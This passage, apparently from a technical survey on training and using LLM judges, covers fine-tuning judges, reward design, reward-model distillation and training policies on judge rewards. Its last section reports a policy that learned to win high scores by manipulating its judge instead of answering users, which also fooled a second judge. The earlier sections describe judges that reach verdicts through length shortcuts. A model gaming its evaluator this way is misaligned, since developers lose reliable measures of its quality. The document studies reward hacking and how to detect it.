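A developer who has a model's weights can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the weights or input would change the output. Gradients can be used to train the model further on new labels, or to estimate which words most affected a score. A hosted judge normally returns only text and perhaps log-probabilities, so a developer can't compute its gradients. It can still supply rewards, because reinforcement learning needs only the reward's value. In Lee and colleagues' method, the reward enters the policy's loss as a plain number, and no gradient passes through the model that produced it.

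## Fine-tuning the judge on preference data

A developer who has the judge's weights can also train it on preference labels. Like a classifier, a fine-tuned judge learns the preferences of the people who labelled the pairs. It still produces text, so it can explain its verdicts, and the developer can still state criteria in its instructions.

Fine-tuning can help a great deal when people's tastes are hard to predict. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment*, used about 120,000 human-labelled pairs of responses to creative tasks, such as writing poems and headlines. GPT-4o, prompted as a judge, picked the annotators' choice in 55.6% of test pairs. A judge they fine-tuned from Qwen2-7B, a small open model, picked it in 72.4%.

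### Supervised training

The simplest method is to train the judge to output only the correct verdict token. To teach it to reason as well, a developer needs example judgments for it to imitate, often from a stronger model. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in three steps in *RM-R1*.

1. A stronger model, such as o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, receives a labelled pair and explains why the winner is better.
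2. The developer adds the label to the end of the explanation.
3. The smaller judge learns to predict every token of this text from the prompt and the two responses.

It took only 8,700 examples to start training ordinary chat models as judges. The judge learns to classify each prompt as either chat or reasoning, which includes mathematics and code. For chat, it writes a weighted list of criteria before comparing the responses. For reasoning, it first solves the problem itself.

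A judge trained only to imitate judgments can learn to phrase them without learning to find errors. Ye and colleagues point out that "answer 1 has logical errors, so the better answer is 2" can be right for one pair, and the same sentence with the numbers swapped can be right for another. When they trained Qwen2-7B only to imitate its own correct judgments, its accuracy on creative tasks rose from 53.6% to just 54.6%.

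### Contrastive training

Contrastive training also gives the judge examples of wrong judgments of the same pair. Like Mahan and colleagues, Ye and colleagues used the labels to sort the judge's own judgments into right and wrong, then used direct preference optimisation to favour the right ones. Their main addition was hints. The untrained judge wrote eight judgments of each pair, then two more, one after a correct hint about which response was better and one after an incorrect hint. They matched right judgments with wrong ones, and counted judgments with no clear verdict as wrong.

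For each pair of right and wrong judgments, the loss starts at 0.69. With the loss's constant set to 0.1, doubling the probability of the right judgment and halving that of the wrong one lowers the loss to 0.63. Ye and colleagues also added a small imitation loss on the right judgment to make training more stable.

Every model in the table started from Qwen2-7B, and all the trained ones used the same labelled pairs.

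| Model | Creative tasks | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | 53.6% | 63.4% | 61.7% |
| Judge, imitation only | 54.6% | 64.2% | 63.5% |
| Judge, contrastive without hints | 61.3% | 77.4% | 68.2% |
| Judge, contrastive with hints | 72.4% | 85.0% | 70.1% |
| Scalar reward model | 69.4% | 84.8% | 69.4% |
| Joint pairwise classifier | 69.2% | 84.6% | 69.6% |

The best judge beat both classifiers by about 3 points on creative tasks. The differences in mathematics and code were not statistically significant.

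Hints helped because, without them, the judge often picks the same response all eight times, which leaves no opposing judgment to contrast. But Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* that a judge that knows the answer sometimes skips the real analysis, especially on reasoning tasks. Mahan and colleagues' judge also did badly on new tasks after learning to imitate explanations written with the answer known. Ye and colleagues' method may avoid this problem because, when it uses hints, it uses them for both the right and wrong judgments. A shortcut that appears in both does little to distinguish them, so training is less likely to reinforce it.

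Learning to write rationales also made the judge less sensitive to length bias in the training data. Ye and colleagues took mathematics pairs with one correct answer and made the correct answer wordier in some of the training pairs. They then tested the judges on pairs where the incorrect answer was wordier. When more than a third of the training data was altered, a judge trained without rationales did significantly worse on this test than one trained with them. On the original test pairs, the two had similar average accuracy.

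### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning treats the judge as the policy and rewards it for reaching the right verdict. The basic reward is

reward = 1 if the verdict matches the label, and 0 otherwise

Most of these judges learn through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several judgments of the same pair. Suppose people preferred "Dolphin and shark" in the earlier example about ocean animals, so the label is A. The judge writes eight judgments, of which six choose A and two choose B. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation:

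judgments that chose A: (1 − 0.75) / 0.43 = 0.58

judgments that chose B: (0 − 0.75) / 0.43 = −1.73

Training then makes every token in the six A judgments more likely and every token in the two B judgments less likely, in proportion to these numbers. If all eight judgments had chosen A, the numbers would all be zero and the judge would learn nothing from the pair. Chen and colleagues therefore trained their *RIGHTDIFF* judge only on pairs that an earlier version had judged correctly between two and six times out of eight.

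*RM-R1* gives wrong verdicts −1 instead of 0. In the example, this produces the same 0.58 and −1.73, because the calculation removes any change in the scale of the rewards. When Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) penalised wrong verdicts in *J1*, scores on individual benchmarks nevertheless differed by up to 6 points, in both directions. These differences are probably chance variation between training runs, so a gain of 2 or 3 points reported in a paper may also be chance.

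The reward can also discourage position bias. J1 tested a version that gives 1 only if the judge is right in both presentation orders. With this reward, its 8-billion-parameter judge changed its verdict when the order was swapped in 28.7% of pairs with a correct answer, down from 36.8%. Its accuracy in a single order fell from 59.2% to 58.4%.

They also trained a judge that scores each response separately, using a reward of 1 when the labelled winner gets the higher score. This judge cannot have position bias, but it gave both responses the same score in 9.4% of pairs. It ranked 53.8% of pairs correctly, or 58.5% if each tie counts as half right, so it was about as accurate as the pairwise judge.

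*FairJudge* combines the three recipes. It uses supervised training to teach a judge to follow stated criteria, contrastive training to make it ignore features such as length and order, and reinforcement learning to make its scores agree with its comparisons. Agreement with PandaLM's human labels rose from 69.6% for the base model to 76.8% with all three stages. Leaving out any one stage gave between 74.1% and 75.7%, so no single stage accounts for most of the gain.

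### What a verdict-only reward misses

In the ocean-animals example, the judge might choose A because it names exactly two species, as the prompt asked, or because it is shorter. Either judgment receives 0.58. Faulty reasoning rarely leads to the right number in a mathematics problem with an open answer, but with only two options it leads to the right verdict half the time by chance.

A judge can reach the right verdict by luck. If it reasons soundly and is right in 60% of cases, and guesses in the other 40%, it will be right 80% of the time, and a quarter of its right verdicts will be lucky guesses. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often right verdicts came with flawed criticism, by comparing judges' criticisms with those that human annotators had written for the same pairs. The criticism was flawed in 26% of right verdicts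 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% from a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge. These figures may be too high, because a judge can have a good reason that the annotator did not mention.

Lucky guesses mostly add noise. A guess earns an average reward of 0.5 and sound reasoning earns more, so enough training still favours sound reasoning. Shortcuts that predict the label are a bigger problem. If the longer response won in 65% of the training pairs, a judge that always picks the longer one and invents a reason earns 0.65 on average. On pairs so difficult that careful reasoning is right only 60% of the time, the shortcut earns more.

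Chen and colleagues found signs of this in an experiment with Qwen3-8B. After supervised training, 11.5% of the judge's verdicts were right but lacked the expected evidence. Reinforcement learning with a reward based only on the verdict raised that share to 21.6%. Accuracy rose from 84.2% to 85.4% on RewardBench but fell from 73.5% to 71.8% on RM-Bench, the test with distracting differences in style.

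### Rewarding the reasons too

Wang and colleagues add a bonus when the judge's main criticisms match the human ones:

reward = 1 + λ × bonus if the verdict is right, and 0 if it is wrong

The bonus is 1 if the similarity score, calculated with GPT-5-mini, is above 0.5, and λ sets its weight. If the annotator wrote that response B names too many animals, a judge that chose A for this reason would get 1 + λ, while one that chose A because it was shorter would get 1.

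Few datasets contain written criticisms, so Wang and colleagues trained a second model to predict the bonus for pairs without them, and kept updating it as the judge's writing changed. They used 164,000 pairs in total and started from DeepSeek-distilled Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. For the smaller judge, they report that the bonus raised average accuracy on seven test sets from 61.6% to 64.8%, but the seven scores they list average 63.4%, so the gain is 1.9 points rather than 3.2.

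In *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained judges on human comments without turning the comments into a reward. They used Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion parameters and HelpSteer3, a dataset in which annotators explain each preference in a sentence or two. The method has four steps.

1. The judge writes a judgment after seeing only the prompt and the two responses.
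2. A copy of the same model also sees the annotator's explanation and calculates the probabilities it would give each next token at every point in that judgment.
3. The developer calculates how much more certain the explanation makes the copy at each point, and discards the 70% of points where its certainty increases most.
4. At the remaining points, training moves the judge's probabilities towards the copy's.

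This lets the judge learn from the specific words it uses to choose its criteria. In one example, the judge gave a probability of 0.83 to naming "Originality" as a criterion for a story. The annotator had stressed factually verifiable details, and the copy of the judge that saw this comment spread its probability over alternatives such as "Correctness" and "Fidelity". Hong and colleagues keep points like this one because they think that copying a single confident word encourages memorisation. Their explanation is speculative, but selecting points this way did improve the scores. The larger judge averaged 82.5% on two benchmarks with the full method, 80.2% without the selection (about the same as with a verdict-only reward), and 79.6% when 70% of the points were discarded at random.

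The gains were largest where the right criterion is debatable. The larger judge's accuracy on RM-Bench's chat pairs rose from 74.1% with the verdict-only reward to 80.5%, but its accuracy on RewardBench 2's mathematics questions fell from 87.4% to 84.2%.

*RIGHTDIFF* makes the judge list the differences between the responses, mark which ones matter, turn those into criteria, and judge each response by them before giving a verdict. Its reward is

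reward = (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0) × share of the reference evidence that the judge found

If the reference for the ocean-animals pair contains only the point that B names three animals, choosing A because it is shorter earns nothing. Chen and colleagues let each statement match only one reference point and count only as many statements as there are reference points. Without that limit, the judge listed an average of 8.1 differences per pair instead of 3.3.

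They collected 109,000 pairs and had a much larger Qwen model write the evidence, keeping only cases where its verdict matched the original label. They used 50,000 pairs for supervised training and 5,000 for reinforcement learning, with Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. For the 8-billion model, the share of correct verdicts that lacked the expected evidence fell to 5.1%. Part of this fall follows from the training itself, which rewarded the judge for matching the reference evidence that the measure also checks for. The rise in RM-Bench accuracy, from 71.8% to 76.1%, is a better sign that the judge improved.

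The next table compares each method with a verdict-only reward on the same base model.

| Method | Judge size | Test | Verdict only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 7 billion | Average of seven test sets | 61.6% | 63.4% |
| Hong and colleagues | 4 billion | Average of RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 | 76.1% | 79.0% |
| Hong and colleagues | 30 billion | Average of RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 | 80.3% | 82.5% |
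| Chen and colleagues | 8 billion | Average of RewardBench and RM-Bench | 78.6% | 81.1% |

The gains are modest, but they also appear on human preferences. On HelpSteer3 pairs, agreement with the human labels rose by about 2.6 points for both Wang and colleagues' smaller judge and *RIGHTDIFF*.

### Fine-tuned judges against scalar reward models

J1, RM-R1 and DeepSeek-GRM (from Liu and colleagues) were the best-known judges trained with reinforcement learning in 2025. The table compares them with scalar reward models from 2024 and 2025. The PPE benchmark has one part based on people's votes on Chatbot Arena and another based on questions with correct answers. RMB is another benchmark for reward models.

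| Judge | Scalar reward model | Test | Judge | Scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1, 8 billion | ArmoRM, 8 billion | PPE, human votes | 60.3% | 60.6% |
| J1, 8 billion | ArmoRM, 8 billion | PPE, correctness | 59.2% | 61.2% |
| J1, 70 billion | DeepSeek-BTRM, 27 billion | PPE, human votes | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| J1, 70 billion | DeepSeek-BTRM, 27 billion | PPE, correctness | 72.9% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 27 billion | DeepSeek-BTRM, 27 billion | PPE, human votes | 64.7% | 68.3% |
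| DeepSeek-GRM, 27 billion | DeepSeek-BTRM, 27 billion | PPE, correctness | 59.8% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 27 billion | DeepSeek-BTRM, 27 billion | RewardBench | 86.0% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 27 billion | DeepSeek-BTRM, 27 billion | RMB | 69.0% | 57.9% |
| RM-R1, 7 billion | Skywork-Reward, 8 billion | RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB | 73.9% | 77.5% |
| RM-R1, 32 billion | INF-ORM, 70 billion | RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB | 81.5% | 78.8% |

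On human votes, the scalar model did better in all three comparisons, though only barely against the smaller J1. The two DeepSeek models are the most closely matched, since they have the same size and number of training pairs. Which one is better depends on the benchmark.

Training a judge on synthetic pairs can improve its reasoning while teaching it almost nothing about people's tastes. To train J1, Whitehouse and colleagues made 22,000 pairs without collecting any human preferences. For chat prompts, the losing response answers a distorted version of the question, and for mathematics it has the wrong final answer. Training on these pairs raised the 70-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on questions with correct answers from 65.7% to 72.9%. Its agreement with human votes rose only from 65.9% to 66.3%, because the pairs didn't record human preferences.

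Larger judges seem to gain more from reasoning, but their lead over classifiers is uncertain. In Wang and colleagues' seven tests, INF-ORM scores 71.8% and a 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 scores 70.4%, reversing the order in the table's last row. Chen and colleagues state that *RIGHTDIFF* surpasses all open-source reward models, but their comparison omits the Skywork model in the table. Skywork's scores in *RM-R1* average 81.3% on RewardBench and RM-Bench, slightly above *RIGHTDIFF*'s 81.1%.

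### What fine-tuning costs

A fine-tuned judge, like a classifier, needs thousands of labels from a population to learn that population's preferences. Training methods that reward the judge's reasons work best when annotators also write comments.

A fine-tuned judge still takes more compute to run than a scalar reward model. J1's pairwise judges generate about 500 tokens per judgment. Taking a majority vote over 32 judgments uses about 16,000 tokens per pair, and it raised the average PPE score by only 1.5 points for the smaller judge and 0.8 for the larger one.

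Fine-tuning can make the judge worse on unfamiliar material, though the examples here are mild. It raised the average score of Wang and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter judge from 66.7% to 73.0%, but on WPB, one of the seven test sets, the score fell from 63.9% to 61.8%. A developer who uses a fine-tuned judge for a new kind of task should therefore also test the original model on that task.

### When the judge is really a classifier

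A judge that outputs only a verdict token is close to a joint pairwise classifier. A judge that also writes a rationale can work like a classifier too, if the rationale doesn't affect its verdict. Ye and colleagues saw some movement in this direction as they trained their mathematics judge on more data. Its rationales became more accurate but supported its verdicts less consistently. When a rationale matched its verdict poorly, the verdict was right only 59.9% of the time, compared with 85.0% overall, so developers can use mismatches to find verdicts to check.

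Ye and colleagues' judges did about equally well on familiar pairs with and without rationales, so accuracy on such pairs will not show whether the reasoning matters. Changing the criteria is a better test. A developer can collect pairs in which one response is more detailed and the other more concise, then ask the judge to prefer detail in one run and brevity in the next. If it picks the same responses both times, it is applying the preferences it learned in training instead of following the instruction. The developer could then get similar labels more cheaply from a scalar reward model.

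## Training a model on judge labels or judge rewards

A developer can also use a judge's verdicts to train a policy, the language model that writes the responses. This is a harder test of the judge than evaluation, because training moves the policy towards responses the judge rates highly, including those it overrates.

### Three ways to train on a judge

| What the judge does | What it replaces | When it runs |
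|---|---|---|
| Labels a fixed set of pairs, which train a reward model | Human labels | Before reinforcement learning |
| Scores each response as the policy writes it | Human labels and the reward model | Throughout training |
| Picks the better of two new responses for preference optimisation | Human labels and the reward model | Throughout training |

Training a reward model on the labels copies the judge into a cheaper classifier, which researchers call distillation. If the judge gives response A a probability of q, and the reward model gives it s = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), the cross-entropy loss for the pair is

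loss = −q × log s − (1 − q) × log(1 − s)

The slope of this loss with respect to the score gap is s − q, so training changes the gap until the reward model's probability, s, equals the judge's, q. If q is 0.6 and the gap is 1, then s is 0.73 and the slope is 0.13, so training narrows the gap towards 0.41. A hard label for A sets q to 1, which makes the slope −0.27, so training widens the gap. Soft labels help only if the judge's probabilities are reasonable, because an overconfident 0.99 pushes the gap towards 4.6.

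Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Lee and colleagues maximised the average of

(1 − β) × reward − β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting policy)

with β at 0.05. A response that has become 20 times as likely as it was at the start costs 0.05 × log 20, or 0.15.

If the judge scores responses directly, its score replaces the reward model's. Lee and colleagues rescaled the judge's mean score from a 1–10 range to a range of −1 to 1, so a score of 7.4 became a reward of 0.42. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) uses a simpler version, in which the judge writes its judgment and matching rules extract the score. This works without log-probabilities, but responses with the same written score get the same reward.

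Direct scoring takes many more judge calls than labelling a fixed dataset. Eight passes through the roughly 117,000 training posts in the summary task would take about 930,000 calls, while judging all 92,000 labelled pairs in both orders takes 184,000 judgments. A developer who only labels a fixed dataset can therefore use a larger judge.

### What people thought of the trained policies

Lee and colleagues asked people to rank responses from policies trained on judge labels, policies trained on human labels, and the starting policies. Three people rated each set of responses. The table shows how often the raters preferred the first policy named in each row, before and after the correction for length.

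| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, corrected | Helpfulness | Helpfulness, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge labels against starting policy | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human labels against starting policy | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| Judge labels against human labels | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

The judge-trained and human-trained policies tied on both tasks. For harmlessness, people rated each response separately and judged 88% of the judge-trained policy's responses harmless, against 76% for the human-trained policy and 64% for the starting policy. Correcting for length slightly widened the judge-trained policy's lead. However, the harmless rate does not measure whether responses were useful, and a policy can raise it by refusing more often.

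The human-trained policies also depended partly on a language-model judge. Lee and colleagues chose the final version of each policy by having a language model compare several versions with the starting policy and by reading a dozen examples themselves.

The two kinds of policy often wrote similar summaries. The human-trained policy sometimes invented plausible details, such as the writer's age, while the judge-trained one sometimes wrote run-on sentences. In a blind comparison on 70 examples, people found no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence.

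Combining human and judge labels did not help. A reward model trained on both produced a policy that beat the starting policy 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone in the same evaluation, and the difference was not significant. Lee and colleagues suggest that it might work better to train on judge labels first and then collect human labels on the resulting policy's responses, or to use far more judge labels than human ones.

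Direct scoring did better than distillation in a test with the smallest PaLM 2 model as the judge. People preferred the directly scored policy's summaries in 60% of comparisons with a policy whose reward model was trained on the same judge's labels, or 56% after correcting for length. For helpful dialogue, the directly scored policy beat the starting policy 66% of the time, even though the judge and the starting policy were the same model.

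Lee and colleagues offer two explanations for the 60%. Distillation may lose some of the judge's information, and a reward model goes out of date as the policy changes. Position bias could be a third. It was strong in this small judge and left little information in many of its pairwise labels, but it cannot affect scores given to one response at a time. The advantage of direct scoring might therefore be smaller with a stronger judge.

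### What agreement fails to measure

Lee and colleagues warn against judging a reward model by its accuracy, and their policy results support the warning. The table shows win rates against the starting policy on the summary task.

| Source of the labels | Reward model accuracy | Win rate | Win rate, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 79.3% | 73% | 61% |
| Largest model, plain prompt | 77.9% | 63% | 59% |
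| Largest model, detailed prompt with reasoning | 74.2% | 71% or 67% | 59% or 63% |
| Smallest model, detailed prompt with reasoning | 66.4% | 68% | 59% |

The third row has two sets of figures because Lee and colleagues report this setup in two comparisons. The difference between the two sets gives some idea of how much the results vary. Reward model accuracy ranges over 13 points, but the corrected win rates all lie between 59% and 63%.

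When people compared the two policies directly, they preferred the one from the 74.2% reward model to the one from the 77.9% model in 59% of comparisons, or 55% after correcting for length. The detailed prompt's labels had also agreed with people slightly more often. The choice of pairs may partly explain the discrepancy, since those agreement figures cover only pairs with confident human labels. The detailed prompt might have been better on clear pairs and worse on close ones. Chance differences between training runs could also have contributed, since only one policy was trained on each set of labels.

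Accuracy measures how often the better response gets the higher score, but reinforcement learning also depends on how much higher the score is. Suppose 1 in 50 responses contains a pattern that a reward model greatly overrates. Only about 4% of random pairs include such a response, so the error can lower accuracy by at most 4 points. But training makes high-scoring responses more common, so most of the policy's responses may soon contain the pattern.

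Random errors do less damage because they do not push the policy in a consistent direction. This may be why the smallest judge's labels were still useful. When its verdict depended on the order of the responses, averaging over both orders moved the label towards 0.5 instead of consistently favouring one kind of response.

Even human preferences can fail to reveal a loss of quality. In *HRLAIF*, Li and colleagues trained a policy on labels from gpt-3.5-turbo, the judge that did no better than chance on multiple-choice questions. After training, people preferred the policy's responses more often, but the share of responses they found satisfactory fell by 4.58 percentage points, or 11 of the 240 test prompts. Li and colleagues attribute the preference gain to better style and the fall in satisfaction to more factual and reasoning errors. With labels from the judge that checked answers, satisfaction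 rose by 2.08 percentage points, or 5 prompts. These changes are small, but they suggest that developers should measure correctness separately from preference.

### Picking the best of several responses

A judge can improve responses without any training if a system samples several responses to a prompt and returns the one the judge scores highest. This is a simpler way than reinforcement learning to test whether the judge can tell apart responses to the same prompt, an ability both methods depend on.

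Landesberg had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would consider acceptable. But GPT-5 picked the best response only 31.6% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Landesberg also measured how much of the possible improvement the judge achieved:

recovery = (quality of judge's pick − quality of random pick) / (quality of best response − quality of random pick)

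With perfect selection, recovery would be 100%. GPT-5 reached 21.0%.

The correlation was misleading because 81% of the variation in the reference scores was between prompts. A judge that gives lower scores on prompts that tend to get poor responses will have a good overall correlation, even if it cannot tell which response to a given prompt is better. After subtracting each prompt's average, the correlation fell to 0.27. GRPO also uses differences from each prompt's average, so this weakness would probably slow training, although Landesberg did not train any policies.

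He then tested five judges on 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

If quality and judge scores followed a joint normal distribution within each prompt, recovery would equal the within-prompt correlation. For all five judges, the two are within 6 points of each other, so the correlation is a useful quick estimate of recovery. Adding deliberately bad responses to the main test raised GPT-5's overall correlation to 0.82 and its recovery to 67.2%, but did not make it any better at choosing between good responses. A developer therefore needs to test the judge on responses that are as similar to each other as the ones it will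 have to choose between.

Some of the loss comes from tied scores, because GPT-5 almost always had two or more responses tied for first place. Temperature scaling cannot break these ties, and comparing every pair of responses is not a reliable fix either. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini recovered 26.2% with separate scores and 12.3% with all six comparisons, which used more than twice as many tokens. On 40 prompts, GPT-5 recovered 79.8% with separate scores and 68.6% with all six comparisons.

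Scoring each response five times and taking the average raised accuracy slightly, from 48.4% to 51.4%, in a pilot on 500 prompts. Another version scored each response once and rescored only the top two when their scores were close. It achieved 51.0% with an average of 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

### When a reward model goes out of date

Developers usually train a reward model on responses from the starting policy or similar models. As the policy changes, its responses become less like the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model trained on summaries of 100 to 160 characters may have learned that longer summaries are usually better. If the policy starts writing 300-character summaries, the reward model may keep giving them higher scores even though readers would find them too long.

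One remedy is to repeatedly sample new pairs from the current policy, label them and retrain the reward model as training continues. Using a judge makes the labels cheaper, but retraining still takes time.

A prompted judge does not go out of date in the same way, because nobody trained it on the starting policy's responses. Its accuracy can still fall if the policy improves until most of its responses are good, because the judge then has to make finer distinctions. The policy can also learn to exploit the judge's errors. Liu and colleagues' survey of reinforcement learning from human feedback describes this danger for reward models, and a judge with fixed weaknesses poses the same problem.

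A developer can update a prompted judge by giving it new information. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) tests this with Claude Haiku 4.5 as both the policy and the judge that scores it. The policy writes plans for alignment research experiments. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, acts as the expert and writes detailed comments on a limited number of responses, and the judge then receives those comments. Longer training was not always better. In at least one setting, the policy's responses became too similar, and the researchers manually stopped training early.

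### Labelling fresh pairs during training

Direct preference optimisation normally uses a fixed set of labelled pairs, which goes out of date just as a reward model does. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced online AI feedback, a method in which a judge labels new pairs throughout training.

1. The current policy writes two responses to a prompt.
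2. The judge picks the better one.
3. Preference optimisation makes that response more likely relative to the other.
4. The updated policy writes the next pair.

Training uses the usual direct preference optimisation loss. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) explains that the update treats the two sampled responses as fixed data, so no gradient passes through the sampling step.

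In human evaluations on several tasks, Guo and colleagues found that this method did better than both preference optimisation on fixed pairs and reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on human feedback. They could also change what the policy learned by editing the judge's prompt.

Both responses in a fresh pair come from the same policy at the same point in training and are often close in quality, so running the judge in both orders is especially important.

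Some datasets combine both kinds of pair. The preference data for Tulu 3, a family of open models, includes responses from an early version of the policy and from a range of other models.

### Methods that need a probability for every pair

A reward model's scores can also depend on which responses the policy produces. In the earlier example, two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If the training data contains only comparisons of A with B and B with C, a Bradley-Terry model fits both results perfectly by scoring A 0.69 above B and B 0.69 above C. It then predicts that 80% of people prefer A to C, when only a third do. If the data instead contains only comparisons of B with C and C with A, the model ranks A last.

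*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) avoids this by using a preference model that takes both responses as input and outputs the probability that one is preferred to the other. The goal of training is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, which is a Nash equilibrium. In the example, a policy that always writes A loses two thirds of its comparisons with one that always writes C. A policy that writes each response a third of the time wins exactly half of its comparisons against any other policy.

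*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the pair probabilities can come from either a trained classifier or a prompted judge. The judge's probabilities need to be well calibrated, because the equilibrium depends on how often each response wins as well as on which one usually wins. A judge that reports a probability of 1 whenever 60% of people prefer a response can change how often the equilibrium policy writes each response.

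*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes the main trade-off. Nash learning does not need the Bradley-Terry assumption, but it has to solve a min-max problem, in which the policy improves against an opponent that is also being optimised, and this is harder than maximising a fixed reward. Nash learning may be closer to ordinary preference optimisation than it looks. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models Through Online Preference Optimisation* proves that Nash mirror descent, one way of finding the equilibrium, is equivalent to identity preference optimisation.

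Later work tries to make the policy less sensitive to errors in the preference model. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) reports that policies trained this way still perform well against a Nash mirror descent baseline on summaries. Three prompted judges compared responses to 1,000 posts. The judging template puts the trained policy's summary first, so position bias could have affected the results. A test with human raters would be more convincing, particularly because a policy can learn to win judges' comparisons without improving.

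### Approval without quality

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, published in March 2026, shows how much a policy's judge scores can differ from its quality. The researchers treated the scores of a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to predict them. They then used these judges to train policies starting from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Finally, they had gpt-oss-120b score the policies' responses to 1,000 new prompts on a scale from 0 to 9.

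Nearly all the policies eventually received close to the maximum score from the judge used to train them. When that judge did not reason, gpt-oss-120b's scores for the policies rose at first and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall, but neither they nor a penalty for moving away from the starting policy prevented it.

With judges that had learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, its scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster. The next table compares four judges by their agreement with gpt-oss-120b, using a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

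| Judge used in training | Agreement | Policy's final scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 0.88 | Low |
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning, with written criteria for each prompt | 0.90 | Low |
| 8 billion parameters, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 0.86 | Low |
| 8 billion parameters, reasoning first copied from gpt-oss-120b | 0.89 | High |

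The second and fourth judges agreed with the standard almost equally often, but the policies trained with them scored very differently. Testing the judges only on a fixed set of pairs would not have revealed this difference.

When the researchers read the Llama policy's output, they found that it had learned to get high scores by manipulating the judge instead of doing what the user asked. All of the roughly 100 examples they inspected used the same strategy. They tried several changes to gpt-oss-120b's prompt, including instructions aimed at this behaviour, but it still gave the responses high scores.

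The strategy also worked on a judge not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark judged here by GPT-4.1, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, where a policy trained with a pairwise reasoning judge scored 86.2%, almost level with OpenAI's o3. Policies trained from the two Qwen models did worse on this benchmark, so the result may depend partly on the starting model.

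GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b were both prompted judges with no training on the policy's earlier responses, and both were fooled. A prompted judge therefore avoids the problem of an outdated training set, but the policy can still over-optimise against it. Testing the policy with a second judge is not a reliable safeguard either, because the two judges may share a weakness.

Pairwise judging gave no protection and made training take about six times as long. The researchers rewarded each response according to how often it beat the others for the same prompt.

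Human checks on the policy's current responses are more informative than further tests on the original gold set, which contains none of the responses the policy learned to write. A developer can sample responses at regular points in training, have people compare them with the starting policy's responses, and stop training if the win rate keeps rising under the judge but not under human comparison. A few hundred comparisons are enough to catch a failure as large as this one.
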